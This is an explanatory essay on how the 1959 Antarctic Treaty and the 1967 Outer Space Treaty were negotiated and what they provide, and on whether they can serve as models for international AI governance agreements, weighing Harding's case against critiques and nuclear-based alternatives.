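# The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty as Models for International AI Agreements

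## What do the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty require, and how were they agreed?

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 are arms control agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union joined during the Cold War. The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases on the continent and suspends the dispute over who owns it. The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from owning any part of space and from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. People who want an international agreement on artificial intelligence look at these treaties because the two rivals accepted the limits before either had a missile base in Antarctica or astronauts on the moon. The treaties also contain rules on ownership, inspection and private companies that a drafter could try to reuse.

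### Antarctica before the treaty

By the mid-1940s seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, the arm of land that points towards South America. In 1952, during this dispute, Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British landing party at Hope Bay, on the peninsula. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing and recognised nobody else's claim, but each held that its past exploration would justify a claim if it ever chose to make one. The United States and Russia still hold that position, which the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) describes as maintaining a "basis of claim".

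Scientists worked around the dispute during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of coordinated measurements of the earth, its atmosphere and the sun that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve countries took part in the Antarctic work, on the informal understanding that nothing they built or did for the programme would count for or against anyone's claim. The United States put a station at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet. The Soviet Union built stations on land that Australia claims, and its scientists showed no sign of leaving when the programme ended.

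Western governments viewed that growing presence with suspicion, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Antarctica as a Model for Global Peace*. In June 1958, treaty talks opened among the seven claimants, the two superpowers, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. The US government led the talks, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union might soon place nuclear weapons on the continent, writes the historian Ryan Musto in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (2019). The Eisenhower administration also liked Antarctica's remoteness, since it did not want to accept limits there that it might have to resist elsewhere. The twelve governments signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it entered into force on 23 June 1961, once all of them had ratified it.

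### The freeze on claims, worked through for Australia and the Soviet Union

Countries could not agree on bases or inspections while any clause might be read as an admission about who owned territory in Antarctica. Article IV addresses this problem. In the official text, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), the article's first paragraph lists three things that signing the treaty does not do. The second bars new or enlarged territorial claims while the treaty is in force, and provides that nothing done during that time can support or weaken an existing claim.

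Australia claims about 42 percent of Antarctica, and in 1956 the Soviet Union opened its Mirny station on that land. Australia considered the station to be on Australian soil, while the Soviet Union held that the land belonged to nobody and that Russian voyages going back to 1820 might one day support a Soviet claim. An ordinary treaty giving scientists free access would have forced one of the two governments to back down. Australia would have seemed to abandon its title if it granted access without conditions, and the Soviet Union would have seemed to recognise that title if it applied for permission.

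Under paragraph 1(a), Australia did not renounce its claim by signing, and under 1(b), the Soviet Union did not renounce any "basis of claim". Under 1(c), the treaty does not change either party's view of the other's position, so the Soviet government could still refuse to recognise Australian sovereignty and Australia could still assert it. Paragraph 2 removes the incentive to compete through activity in Antarctica, because nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim. Another thirty years of Soviet winters at Mirny, or of Australian laws and stations, would not strengthen either country's case. Paragraph 2 also forbids new claims and the enlargement of existing ones.

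Both governments made concessions: the Soviet Union could not turn its "basis" into a claim while the treaty lasted, and Australia had to accept foreign stations that it could neither license nor remove. But neither had to change what it told its own public. Article VIII limits the remaining conflict by making inspectors and exchange scientists answer only to the courts of their own country, so a Soviet physicist on exchange at an Australian station would have remained under Soviet law. For other disputes over jurisdiction, the treaty requires only that the countries involved consult each other. If the treaty ended, so would the freeze, and the old dispute would return unchanged.

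### The other working articles of the Antarctic Treaty

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for "peaceful purposes only". It bans all measures of a military nature, including but not limited to bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any weapon. Governments may still send military personnel and equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose, which was a practical necessity because navies and air forces then provided much of the transport.

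Articles II and III of the Antarctic Treaty make the scientific practices of the International Geophysical Year law. Scientists may work anywhere on the continent. Governments agree to exchange research plans, personnel and results, and to make the results freely available, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves each government room to decide what is feasible.

Article V of the Antarctic Treaty bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. The explosion ban covers engineering uses as well as weapons tests, and Musto credits the Argentine delegation with doing more than any other to secure it. Nuclear power stayed legal, and the US Navy ran a small reactor at its McMurdo station from 1962 to 1972. The treaty applies south of 60°S, but Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas within that area, so a submarine carrying nuclear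 missiles may cross the Southern Ocean.

The inspection rule in Article VII is unusually strong. Each state with decision-making rights may name its own nationals as observers, who have "complete freedom of access at any time" to any part of Antarctica. They may inspect stations, installations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft wherever they load or unload. The inspecting state doesn't need permission or grounds for suspicion, and there is no limit on the number of inspections. It may also inspect any area from the air. Every party must give the others advance notice of its expeditions, its occupied stations and any military personnel or equipment it means to bring.

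Article IX sets up the meetings at which the parties govern Antarctica. The twelve original signatories always have a seat, while a state that joins later has one only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" there, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. States with a seat are called Consultative Parties. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) counts 29 of them among the treaty's 58 parties, and more than 500 recommendations, measures, decisions and resolutions adopted at their meetings. Separate agreements on seals, marine living resources and environmental protection have since been added, and together with the treaty's original fourteen articles they form the Antarctic treaty regime.

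A measure takes effect only when all the Consultative Parties entitled to attend the meeting have approved it. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, explains that in practice this gives each of them a veto, including over the admission of new Consultative Parties. At the meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, Belarus, Canada and Türkiye applied for consultative status and none obtained it. Russia questioned whether Canada, which has no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure, did enough science. Other parties had doubts about Belarus's research, and Ukraine, a Consultative Party, had reason to oppose Belarus because it is an ally of Russia. On Ferrada's account, the scientific requirement matters, but governments' wider disputes also influence how they apply it.

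The treaty has no expiry date and is hard to leave. Every Consultative Party must agree to an amendment. Since 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any Consultative Party has been able to call a review conference, where a majority can approve changes. If those changes have not entered into force within two years of being sent to the parties, a party can give notice and leave two years later, so withdrawal takes at least four years from the date the changes are sent out. Disputes go to the International Court of Justice only if all the states involved consent.

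### From the UN resolutions of 1963 to the Outer Space Treaty

Western governments began to propose limits on the military use of space in 1957. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Outer Space Treaty* says the Soviet Union refused because it was then testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch the first artificial satellite. For several years, Soviet negotiators would discuss space only as part of a wider disarmament package that also dealt with American missile bases abroad.

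Their position changed in 1963. In August the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready to agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and the US ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, replied that the United States did not intend to put them there. On 17 October the Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which called on all states not to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The resolution included no means of verification, but the US government accepted it because it thought its own tracking stations could detect a violation. In December the Assembly adopted Resolution 1962, a declaration of legal principles for space that already included the ban on national ownership and the rule that states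 are responsible for private operators.

Neither resolution was legally binding. In June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft of a binding treaty. The American draft dealt only with the moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space, and the United States accepted the wider scope. Private talks that December settled the last disagreements, which were mainly about access to facilities on celestial bodies, the reporting of space activities and the use of military equipment.

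The UN General Assembly endorsed the text of the Outer Space Treaty on 19 December 1966. The treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October, according to *Status of International Agreements Relating to Activities in Outer Space* (2020) from UNOOSA, the UN's space office. Between those two dates, the US Senate consented without a dissenting vote, according to the treaty history that Defense Daily reproduces. The Secure World Foundation (2025), a research group on space policy, counted 116 parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* shows that Latvia and Malaysia joined later in 2025, which makes 118.

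### What the Outer Space Treaty allows and forbids

Article I declares that the exploration and use of space shall be for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of economic or scientific development. It gives every state the freedom to explore, do science and reach all areas of celestial bodies. These freedoms are definite enough to rely on, but the duty to benefit all countries is much vaguer because the article sets out no way of sharing revenue, data or technology.

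Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, the non-appropriation rule, bars states from acquiring space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty over it, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means" (text from the US Federal Aviation Administration). Planting a flag or staffing a base therefore gives a state no title to the ground. The Antarctic negotiators faced seven existing territorial claims and could only freeze them. Nobody had yet claimed the moon in 1967, so the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty could rule out national ownership altogether.

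A recent dispute tested governments' commitment to this rule. When Colombia ratified the treaty in March 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit is part of Colombia. Positions in this orbit, high above the equator, are valuable because a satellite there stays over the same point on the earth. Ten governments objected between January and November 2025. Nine cited Article II, while Sweden objected more generally that the declaration went against the treaty's object and purpose. Although the United States and Russia agreed on little else at the time, the Dutch record shows that both objected, on 8 April and 12 May respectively.

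Article IV, on weapons, is narrower than its reputation, and it works differently in different places:

- In orbit, on celestial bodies and anywhere else in outer space, states may not place or station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction.
- On the moon and other celestial bodies only, states may not build military bases, installations or fortifications, test any type of weapon or hold manoeuvres. Use of these bodies must be exclusively peaceful, although military personnel may take part in research.

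The treaty leaves many military uses of space legal. A state may put a conventional weapon in orbit, such as a satellite built to ram or shoot another satellite, because the orbital ban covers only weapons of mass destruction. It may also fire a nuclear missile through space, because a warhead travelling between continents is neither in orbit nor stationed anywhere. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* confirms that such missiles are allowed. It adds that the treaty doesn't define "weapons of mass destruction", though most readers take the phrase to cover nuclear, chemical and biological arms. Article IV requires exclusively peaceful use of celestial bodies but not of the space between them, which counts against some analysts' argument that the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes rule out every weapon in space. Satellites for spying and military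 communications are legal on any common reading. In arms control terms, Article IV is a deployment limit, because it restricts where states may put nuclear weapons but not how many they may build.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for what its nationals do in space, whether they work for a government agency or a private company. Private operators need "authorization and continuing supervision" from their state. A company can launch a satellite, but its government has to license and monitor the company and answer to other countries if it breaks the treaty. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted room for companies. Of the treaty's articles, this one is the most obviously relevant to industries led by private firms, such as AI.

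Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties on a reciprocal basis. Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult and take safety precautions. The treaty provides no comparable right to inspect objects in orbit, so each state relies on its own observations to check compliance with the ban on orbiting nuclear weapons.

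The Outer Space Treaty is easier to leave than the Antarctic Treaty. Under Article XVI, a party may withdraw by written notice, which takes effect after one year. The treaty also has no equivalent of the Antarctic consultative meetings, where parties meet regularly and can adopt new measures.

### The Antarctic model in space and in the Arctic

The two treaties resemble each other by design. On 22 September 1960, less than a year after the signing in Washington, Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the principles of the Antarctic Treaty should apply to outer space. He proposed that states make no claims of sovereignty over celestial bodies, conduct no warlike activities on them and, subject to verification, put no weapons of mass destruction into orbit. His administration had at first treated Antarctica as a special case with no lessons for anywhere else. Musto traces this change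 to officials such as Herman Phleger, the chief US negotiator, who told Congress that the treaty set a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on celestial bodies in language that Musto calls near identical to that of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty. Its inspection rules are weaker. The United States asked for the same unrestricted access as in Antarctica, but the Soviet Union argued, in effect, that a surprise visit to a pressurised station on another world could kill someone, and it prevailed. Musto calls the resulting inspections "pre-approved". The treaty's inspection article provides for notice and consultation, which is slightly less than a right to refuse but still far more restrictive than the Antarctic rule that observers may arrive at any time.

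Musto's longer study, *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* (2019), also finds that negotiators of later agreements took broad inspiration from Antarctica, but that regional differences limited how much they could copy. The superpowers swapped roles in the talks that led to the Seabed Treaty of 1971. The Soviet Union wanted full demilitarisation of the ocean floor, while the United States held out for a ban on nuclear weapons alone, arguing that it would be easier to enforce. Latin American diplomats, who declared their own populated region free of nuclear weapons in 1967, were rather dismissive of the Antarctic Treaty, which had done the same for "eternal snow".

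The idea of a similar treaty for the Arctic has made no progress, though the region looks like the natural next candidate and an American editorial was already recommending one in late 1959. Part of the region is Russian or American territory, and nuclear submarines from both countries have patrolled its waters for decades, so an Arctic treaty would have to remove forces that are already there, whereas the Antarctic Treaty only had to keep them out. In May 2008 the five states that border the Arctic Ocean (Canada, Denmark, Norway, Russia and the United States) declared at Ilulissat in Greenland that they saw "no need to develop a new comprehensive international legal regime" for it. They pointed to the existing law of the sea, which gives coastal states rights over the seabed and its resources. Musto reads the declaration as a clear rejection of the Antarctic model. The Arctic Council, where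 these states and their neighbours cooperate, has no mandate to discuss military matters.

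## Who has proposed these treaties as models for AI, and what do they argue?

Verity Harding, a British policy researcher who for years ran global policy at Google DeepMind, is the main advocate of the Outer Space Treaty as a lesson for AI. No one seems to have made a comparable case for the Antarctic Treaty, which mostly appears in lists of past diplomatic successes. People who draft AI agreements tend to work from nuclear and chemical arms control instead.

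### Harding's argument

Harding's *Lessons from history*, an August 2020 essay for Cambridge University's Bennett Institute for Public Policy, replied to people in the AI field who doubted that governments could agree even on general principles. They had reason to doubt it, since AI might prove an enormous advance, nobody knew when or how it would arrive, and the leading powers were already posturing over it. Harding points out that much the same was true of space in the 1960s, yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty at a time she judges "at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world".

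She also defends how little the treaty covers, calling its limited nature "a feature and not a flaw". The negotiators settled for what they could agree on rather than waiting until they could predict every problem. As a result, the treaty had been in force for 21 months when Apollo 11 landed on the moon in July 1969.

Harding's early conclusion from her research was that political leadership matters a great deal. She thinks President Kennedy's promise to put a man on the moon within the decade pushed policymakers to deal with the new technology. She sees similar leadership in the British government's handling of embryo research and the Clinton administration's handling of internet domain names. She argues that governments act on new technology for geopolitical reasons, sometimes to build something and sometimes to hold back a rival, so anyone who wants rules for AI needs to know what would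 motivate governments to act. She finds the usual picture of a US-China arms race too crude to explain those motives, since it leaves out the European Union, Japan, Africa and the ties between Britain, Canada and France.

The point about leadership is rather one-sided as history. The treaty also depended on the Soviet Union changing its position in 1963, which an American president's ambitions don't explain.

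Harding thinks the treaty will probably not last as the framework for governing space, and that it is no help with private satellite companies, space debris, the US Space Force or British preparations for "satellite wars". She says the drafters did not foresee that the technology would become so cheap, or that anyone but a government could afford to explore space. She concedes slightly too much here, because Article VI shows that the drafters did expect private operators. But they wrote no detailed rules for the business those companies would do, such as buying and selling assets in space.

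Harding developed the case in her 2024 book, *AI Needs You*, which covers the space race, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the early internet. Princeton University Press' page for the book presents it as a rejection of the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. In her own summary, *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, Harding explains that she cares less about which superpower had the better satellites than about how they reached agreement. She sees the treaty as grounds for hope because it shows that compromise was possible even when nuclear war was a real threat.

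### Khan and Chesterman respond

The news site Quartz discussed Harding's essay in 2020, when governments' efforts on AI had achieved little. In 2018, Canada and France had tried to set up an international body to regulate AI, with the support of the G7 group of rich democracies, but the United States blocked the plan. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the G20 adopted statements of principle in 2019. Quartz contrasted the OECD's line that AI "should benefit people and the planet" with the Outer Space Treaty's ban on military bases on celestial bodies. This comparison makes the treaty look stronger than it is, because it sets the OECD's vaguest language against one of the treaty's firmest articles. Article I of the treaty, which says space exploration must benefit all countries, is about as vague as the OECD's line.

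Quartz also quoted Zia Khan, who headed the Rockefeller Foundation's work on technology and innovation. Khan thought that a fixed set of AI rules would probably be wrong, or would soon be out of date, and that governments would have "no way to tweak them". He wanted governments to create a standing body that could revise the rules as the world changed. The Outer Space Treaty has no such body, so his criticism is a reason to look at the Antarctic Treaty, whose Consultative Parties fill this role at their meetings. Those meetings can be slow to change the rules, though, because each Consultative Party has a veto.

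Khan also argued that AI, unlike the rockets of the 1960s, was already everywhere. Businesses were using algorithms to automate their operations, and he feared that societies would come to depend on AI, as they had on oil, before thinking hard about its effects. He said this two years before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has become more widespread since. That is a problem for Harding's argument about timing. In 1967 no country had a base on the moon, so a ban on moon bases disrupted nobody. But spy satellites were already in orbit, and the treaty did not restrict them. If AI followed the same pattern, an early agreement might cover systems that nobody had yet built while leaving most existing uses unrestricted.

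Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, made a longer critique in his review of Harding's book in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026). Harding writes in the book that AI, like space in the mid-twentieth century, is "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman calls this an exaggeration and adds in a footnote that neither field was ever really blank. The history of the Outer Space Treaty supports him, since its negotiators were largely turning the UN resolutions of 1963 into binding law.

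This correction weakens Harding's phrasing more than her argument. If the Outer Space Treaty grew out of non-binding resolutions, AI diplomacy may be on a similar path at an earlier stage. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which Chesterman cites. It is much more general than the 1963 resolution on weapons in orbit, which named a type of weapon and a place where states should not put it.

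Chesterman also finds space a "curious" choice for a book that wants the public to have more say over technology. He writes that private interests now drive space exploration, and that one person, Elon Musk, dominates the American programme and is also a leading figure in AI. He would have preferred the limits on weapons of mass destruction as an example of control, and water or electricity supply as an example of technology that benefits everyone.

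The two governments' 1967 agreement is harder to copy now that companies lead in space. Those governments ran the space programmes they were promising to restrain. In AI, Chesterman notes, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022, so a government that signed an AI treaty would mostly be making promises about what private firms do.

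The treaty also fits poorly with the book's call for public participation, because American and Soviet diplomats settled its last disputed points in private talks. It better supports Harding's belief in political leaders. According to Chesterman, she says the success of the space race depended on three American presidents, Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson. Yet Harding writes that there is now "neither the political will nor capacity" to lead in this way, and Chesterman sees little hope of change under President Trump. If agreement in the 1960s depended on leadership that is now missing, the precedent is less encouraging than she suggests.

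Chesterman accepts Harding's broader message that the people building AI should not decide its future alone. Neither he nor Khan disputes that two hostile governments agreed on binding rules for a field while it was still new. That precedent shows such agreements are possible, but it gives drafters little guidance on what an AI treaty should contain.

### The Antarctic Treaty in writing on AI

The Antarctic Treaty is attractive as a model because it kept military competition off a continent while scientists went on working there. Few writers on AI have taken the comparison further than that. In *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new international bodies to govern AI, along with dozens of existing institutions that could serve as models. They cite Harding on the Outer Space Treaty and list the Antarctic regime among the examples they thought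 promising but that nobody had yet invoked for AI.

Maas and Villalobos draw on the Antarctic regime's Committee for Environmental Protection, not on its freeze on claims or open inspection. The committee, a later addition to the regime, gives expert advice to the Consultative Parties. Maas and Villalobos suggest it as a model for a scientific body on AI because it combines building agreement among scientists with managing risks. Most proposals for such a body are modeled on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC.

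Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, draws on both treaties in *The AI Military Race* (2023). The abstract on the university's *Denise Garcia, Professor of Political Science and International Affairs* page lists them as successes, along with the bans on nuclear and chemical weapons, limits on nuclear testing, and the protection of the ozone layer, the oceans and the Arctic. In Global Policy's *Book Review*, Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, writes that in Garcia's view these cases all reduced distrust, took precautions, gave scientists a role and created "spheres of peace".

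The last of these describes Antarctica and the moon well, but less clearly describes the Arctic, with its nuclear submarines. As Pytlak reads the book, Garcia's main proposal is a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without adequate human involvement. A ban on a class of weapon is more like the Chemical Weapons Convention than like a rule that keeps all weapons out of one place. The book's final chapter, *A global framework to govern military AI*, is closer to the two treaties. There Garcia calls for a norm on the peaceful uses of AI and for treating AI as a "global common".

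Brookings' *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence* mentions outer space only briefly, in a list of past treaty subjects that also includes landmines and the treatment of prisoners of war.

### What the drafters use instead

The most popular model for enforcing AI rules is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and inspects nuclear facilities. Maas and Villalobos found that a significant part of the literature refers to some kind of "IAEA for AI", and Chesterman has proposed one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and she considers nuclear models dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. She searched specifically for nuclear comparisons, so her count isn't evidence of how far they outnumber the alternatives.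 The survey by Maas and Villalobos is better evidence of that because it is wider.

Comparative studies make similar choices. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examined the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. A 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

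Draft AI treaties draw on arms control agreements. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, took principles from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cite those two agreements and about ten others, including a 1922 treaty on the size of navies. The notes mention neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the Outer Space Treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also cites nuclear arms treaties and the 1922 naval treaty, along with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Paris Agreement on climate.

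The drafters made these choices partly because they want to stop people from building something. For instance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training AI systems above a set amount of compute. This is a development limit, a rule against creating a technology at all. The Chemical Weapons Convention also sets a development limit by barring its members from developing or producing chemical weapons, whereas the Outer Space Treaty's rule on nuclear weapons limits only their deployment.

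Another reason is that the drafters worry about cheating, and the weapons treaties offer decades of experience with it. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no formal means of verification, and ran a secret weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people. Other governments learned its full scale only when scientists defected. Inspections can also take a long time to arrange. The IAEA's model inspection agreement came some thirteen years after the agency's founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The Antarctic Treaty deserves more attention from these writers because it gave its original members inspection rights as soon as it took effect.

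The history of nuclear arms control gives much less support to Harding's claim that rivals can agree early. The first serious attempt at international control, the American-sponsored Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. On that reading, the United States and China would first need a shared idea of a stable balance in AI. The Outer Space Treaty is valuable to Harding because it is one of the few cases of early agreement between rivals, even though it offers little to someone drafting an AI treaty.

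Hatz defends nuclear comparisons by arguing that a precedent can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly, because it can show what won't work or make an ambitious proposal respectable enough to discuss. Her argument would also apply to Harding, who uses the space treaty mostly to make an ambitious proposal respectable.

Some arguments for cooperation rely less on precedent. In November 2026, Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* adds that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. If Martin and Kelly are right about the incentives, an agreement would not depend on having a leader like Kennedy.

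## Do the treaties show that rival powers will restrain a technology they value?

The treaties are weak evidence that rival powers will restrain a technology they value, because the United States and the Soviet Union had little use for missile bases in Antarctica or nuclear weapons in orbit when they agreed not to put them there. The treaties are better evidence that a rule agreed while little is at stake can still be in force decades later.

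Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, looked for cases in which major powers had agreed not to develop a powerful weapon that nothing else could replace, and found no clear one. The major powers that joined the Biological Weapons Convention gave up weapons that could harm their own side and added little for countries with nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that didn't yet work well, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look viable.

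Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Outer Space Treaty is only an apparent exception. They say that anyone can observe what happens in space, that the treaty limited the deployment of weapons but not their development, and that few people thought the banned weapons would be militarily effective.

Their general claim is hard to disprove because, whenever great powers give up a weapon, a historian can usually find an official who thought it was of little use. The United States and Russia each destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons under international inspection, but that doesn't count as a counterexample, since both had other weapons to rely on. The three points about space are easier to check.

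### Could other countries detect a nuclear weapon in orbit?

Radars and telescopes can track a satellite, but they don't show what is inside it. Cotterell (2026) points out in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* that no international agreement sets out how to check whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon. Three think tanks that held expert talks on the problem concluded in November 2026 that such checks are feasible but challenging. The options they identified include inviting inspectors to examine a satellite before launch.

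Space was less transparent in 1967 than Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, but this does little to strengthen the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent. Two hostile governments accepted a ban that they could only partly check, probably because neither expected to lose much if the other cheated. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the same about the unverified Biological Weapons Convention.

### The Soviet orbital missile

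The Soviet Union tested the limits of the Outer Space Treaty almost immediately with its fractional orbital bombardment system, which Soviet engineers had begun developing in 1962. An ordinary Soviet missile aimed at the United States would have flown over the Arctic, which American radars monitored. The new missile would instead put its warhead into a low orbit, so that it could approach from the south. A rocket would then slow the warhead so that it fell on its target before completing one trip round the earth.

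The Soviet Union tested the system repeatedly in 1967, while governments were signing and ratifying the treaty. On 3 November, less than four weeks after the treaty took effect, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, publicly revealed the programme. He said it did not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete a full orbit and the tests probably carried no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union later deployed 18 of these missiles in silos and kept them until 1983.

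This case shows how much a deployment limit can still permit. The US government read the treaty as allowing the Soviet Union to design, build and test a nuclear weapon that travelled through orbit, and to keep it ready on the ground. A limit on development would have been far more demanding. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that development is harder to monitor than deployment and harder to reverse once someone discovers a violation. A country can also respond to a rival's deployment with its own more quickly than it can start a research programme from nothing.

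The Soviet missile also shows that orbital weapons had some use, since Soviet planners paid for one. But they bought only 18, when they had well over a thousand ordinary intercontinental missiles. McNamara thought the orbital version was less accurate and carried a smaller payload. American officials had already rejected keeping bombs in orbit permanently. In September 1962 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that either side could do it but it would not be a rational strategy. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and it is harder to control and maintain than a missile in a silo.

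Nuclear weapons had a clearer use against satellites. In 1962 the United States set off a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Cotterell reports that 24 satellites were already in orbit or went up within weeks, and that the explosion damaged at least a third of them. From 1964 into the 1970s, the US military kept nuclear-armed missiles on a Pacific island to shoot down satellites. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), Soviet planners saw destroying American satellites as part of their wider plan for nuclear war.

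Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that the superpowers had "largely given up on weaponizing space" by 1967. The Soviet Union even fired a gun from its Salyut-3 space station in the 1970s, as Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) recount in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*. But this history mostly supports Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument, because each superpower kept the space weapons it wanted and the treaty banned the ones that neither wanted very much.

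### Did anyone give up more in Antarctica?

The same objection applies to the Antarctic Treaty, perhaps more strongly. Antarctica was far from any target that either superpower cared about, and a missile base there would have been very hard to supply.

The parties to the Antarctic Treaty did give up some things. In 1946–47 the US Navy sent about 4,700 men to Antarctica on Operation Highjump, partly to train for fighting in polar conditions, and the treaty later banned such manoeuvres. The seven claimants also gave up any practical hope of keeping other countries off the land they claimed. This was a real sacrifice for Argentina, Chile and Britain, which had sent armed men to the region. But the claimants were limiting a dispute over territory rather than a technology.

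### The case for agreeing early

Supporters of early agreement can accept all of this and still defend the treaties as models. They can argue that governments agreed because the stakes were low, and that once a technology is valuable it is too late to start. On this view, the important question is whether the rule still holds once the stakes rise.

Emery-Xu and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a veil of ignorance, under which people choose rules without knowing their place in society. A government that doesn't know whether it will win a technological race has reason to accept rules that limit the race and protect the losers. Once it expects to win, it has less reason to accept them. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that limits on AI might be easiest to agree on before any country pulls too far ahead or develops capabilities it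 wants to hide.

### Antarctic mining and fishing

The Antarctic Treaty does not mention mining. This omission mattered little in 1959, but interest in mining grew in the 1970s, when oil prices rose sharply and a research ship found traces of natural gas under the Ross Sea. The Consultative Parties feared that a discovery would revive the dispute over who owned the land, so they spent six years negotiating rules before anyone found a deposit worth exploiting. In June 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls.

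The convention never took effect. In practice, every claimant had to ratify it, and in 1989 Australia and France refused. Environmental groups had campaigned against it, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska that March made polar drilling look much worse. In October 1991 the parties instead signed a protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The protocol took effect in 1998. From 2048 any Consultative Party can call a conference to review the ban, but lifting it would require every state that was a Consultative Party in 1991 to ratify the change.

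The 1991 ban on mining in Antarctica is the best evidence in either treaty regime that early agreement can lead to restraint later. The 1959 treaty had set aside the ownership dispute and given the parties a regular place to negotiate, which they used 32 years later to agree on this much stricter rule. Still, nobody had found a deposit that was profitable to mine, so the parties gave up possible future income rather than an existing industry.

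Fishing is a harder test, because companies already make money from it. A separate commission, which also works by consensus, manages marine life around Antarctica. Its members last created a large protected area in 2016, in the Ross Sea, and China and Russia have repeatedly blocked others. In October 2026 the members failed to agree on a new one for the tenth year in a row (Heath 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). They also did not revise the fishing rules, while pressure grew to expand the krill harvest (Heilprin 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat, and that companies sell as fish feed and food supplements.

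Because Antarctic decisions require consensus, a few governments could refuse to allow mining, which helped to stop it. The same requirement now helps countries that want to fish, because a few governments can block new protection. An AI agreement that required consensus would probably also favor whatever rule was already in place, which would protect a strict early rule but make a weak one very hard to tighten.

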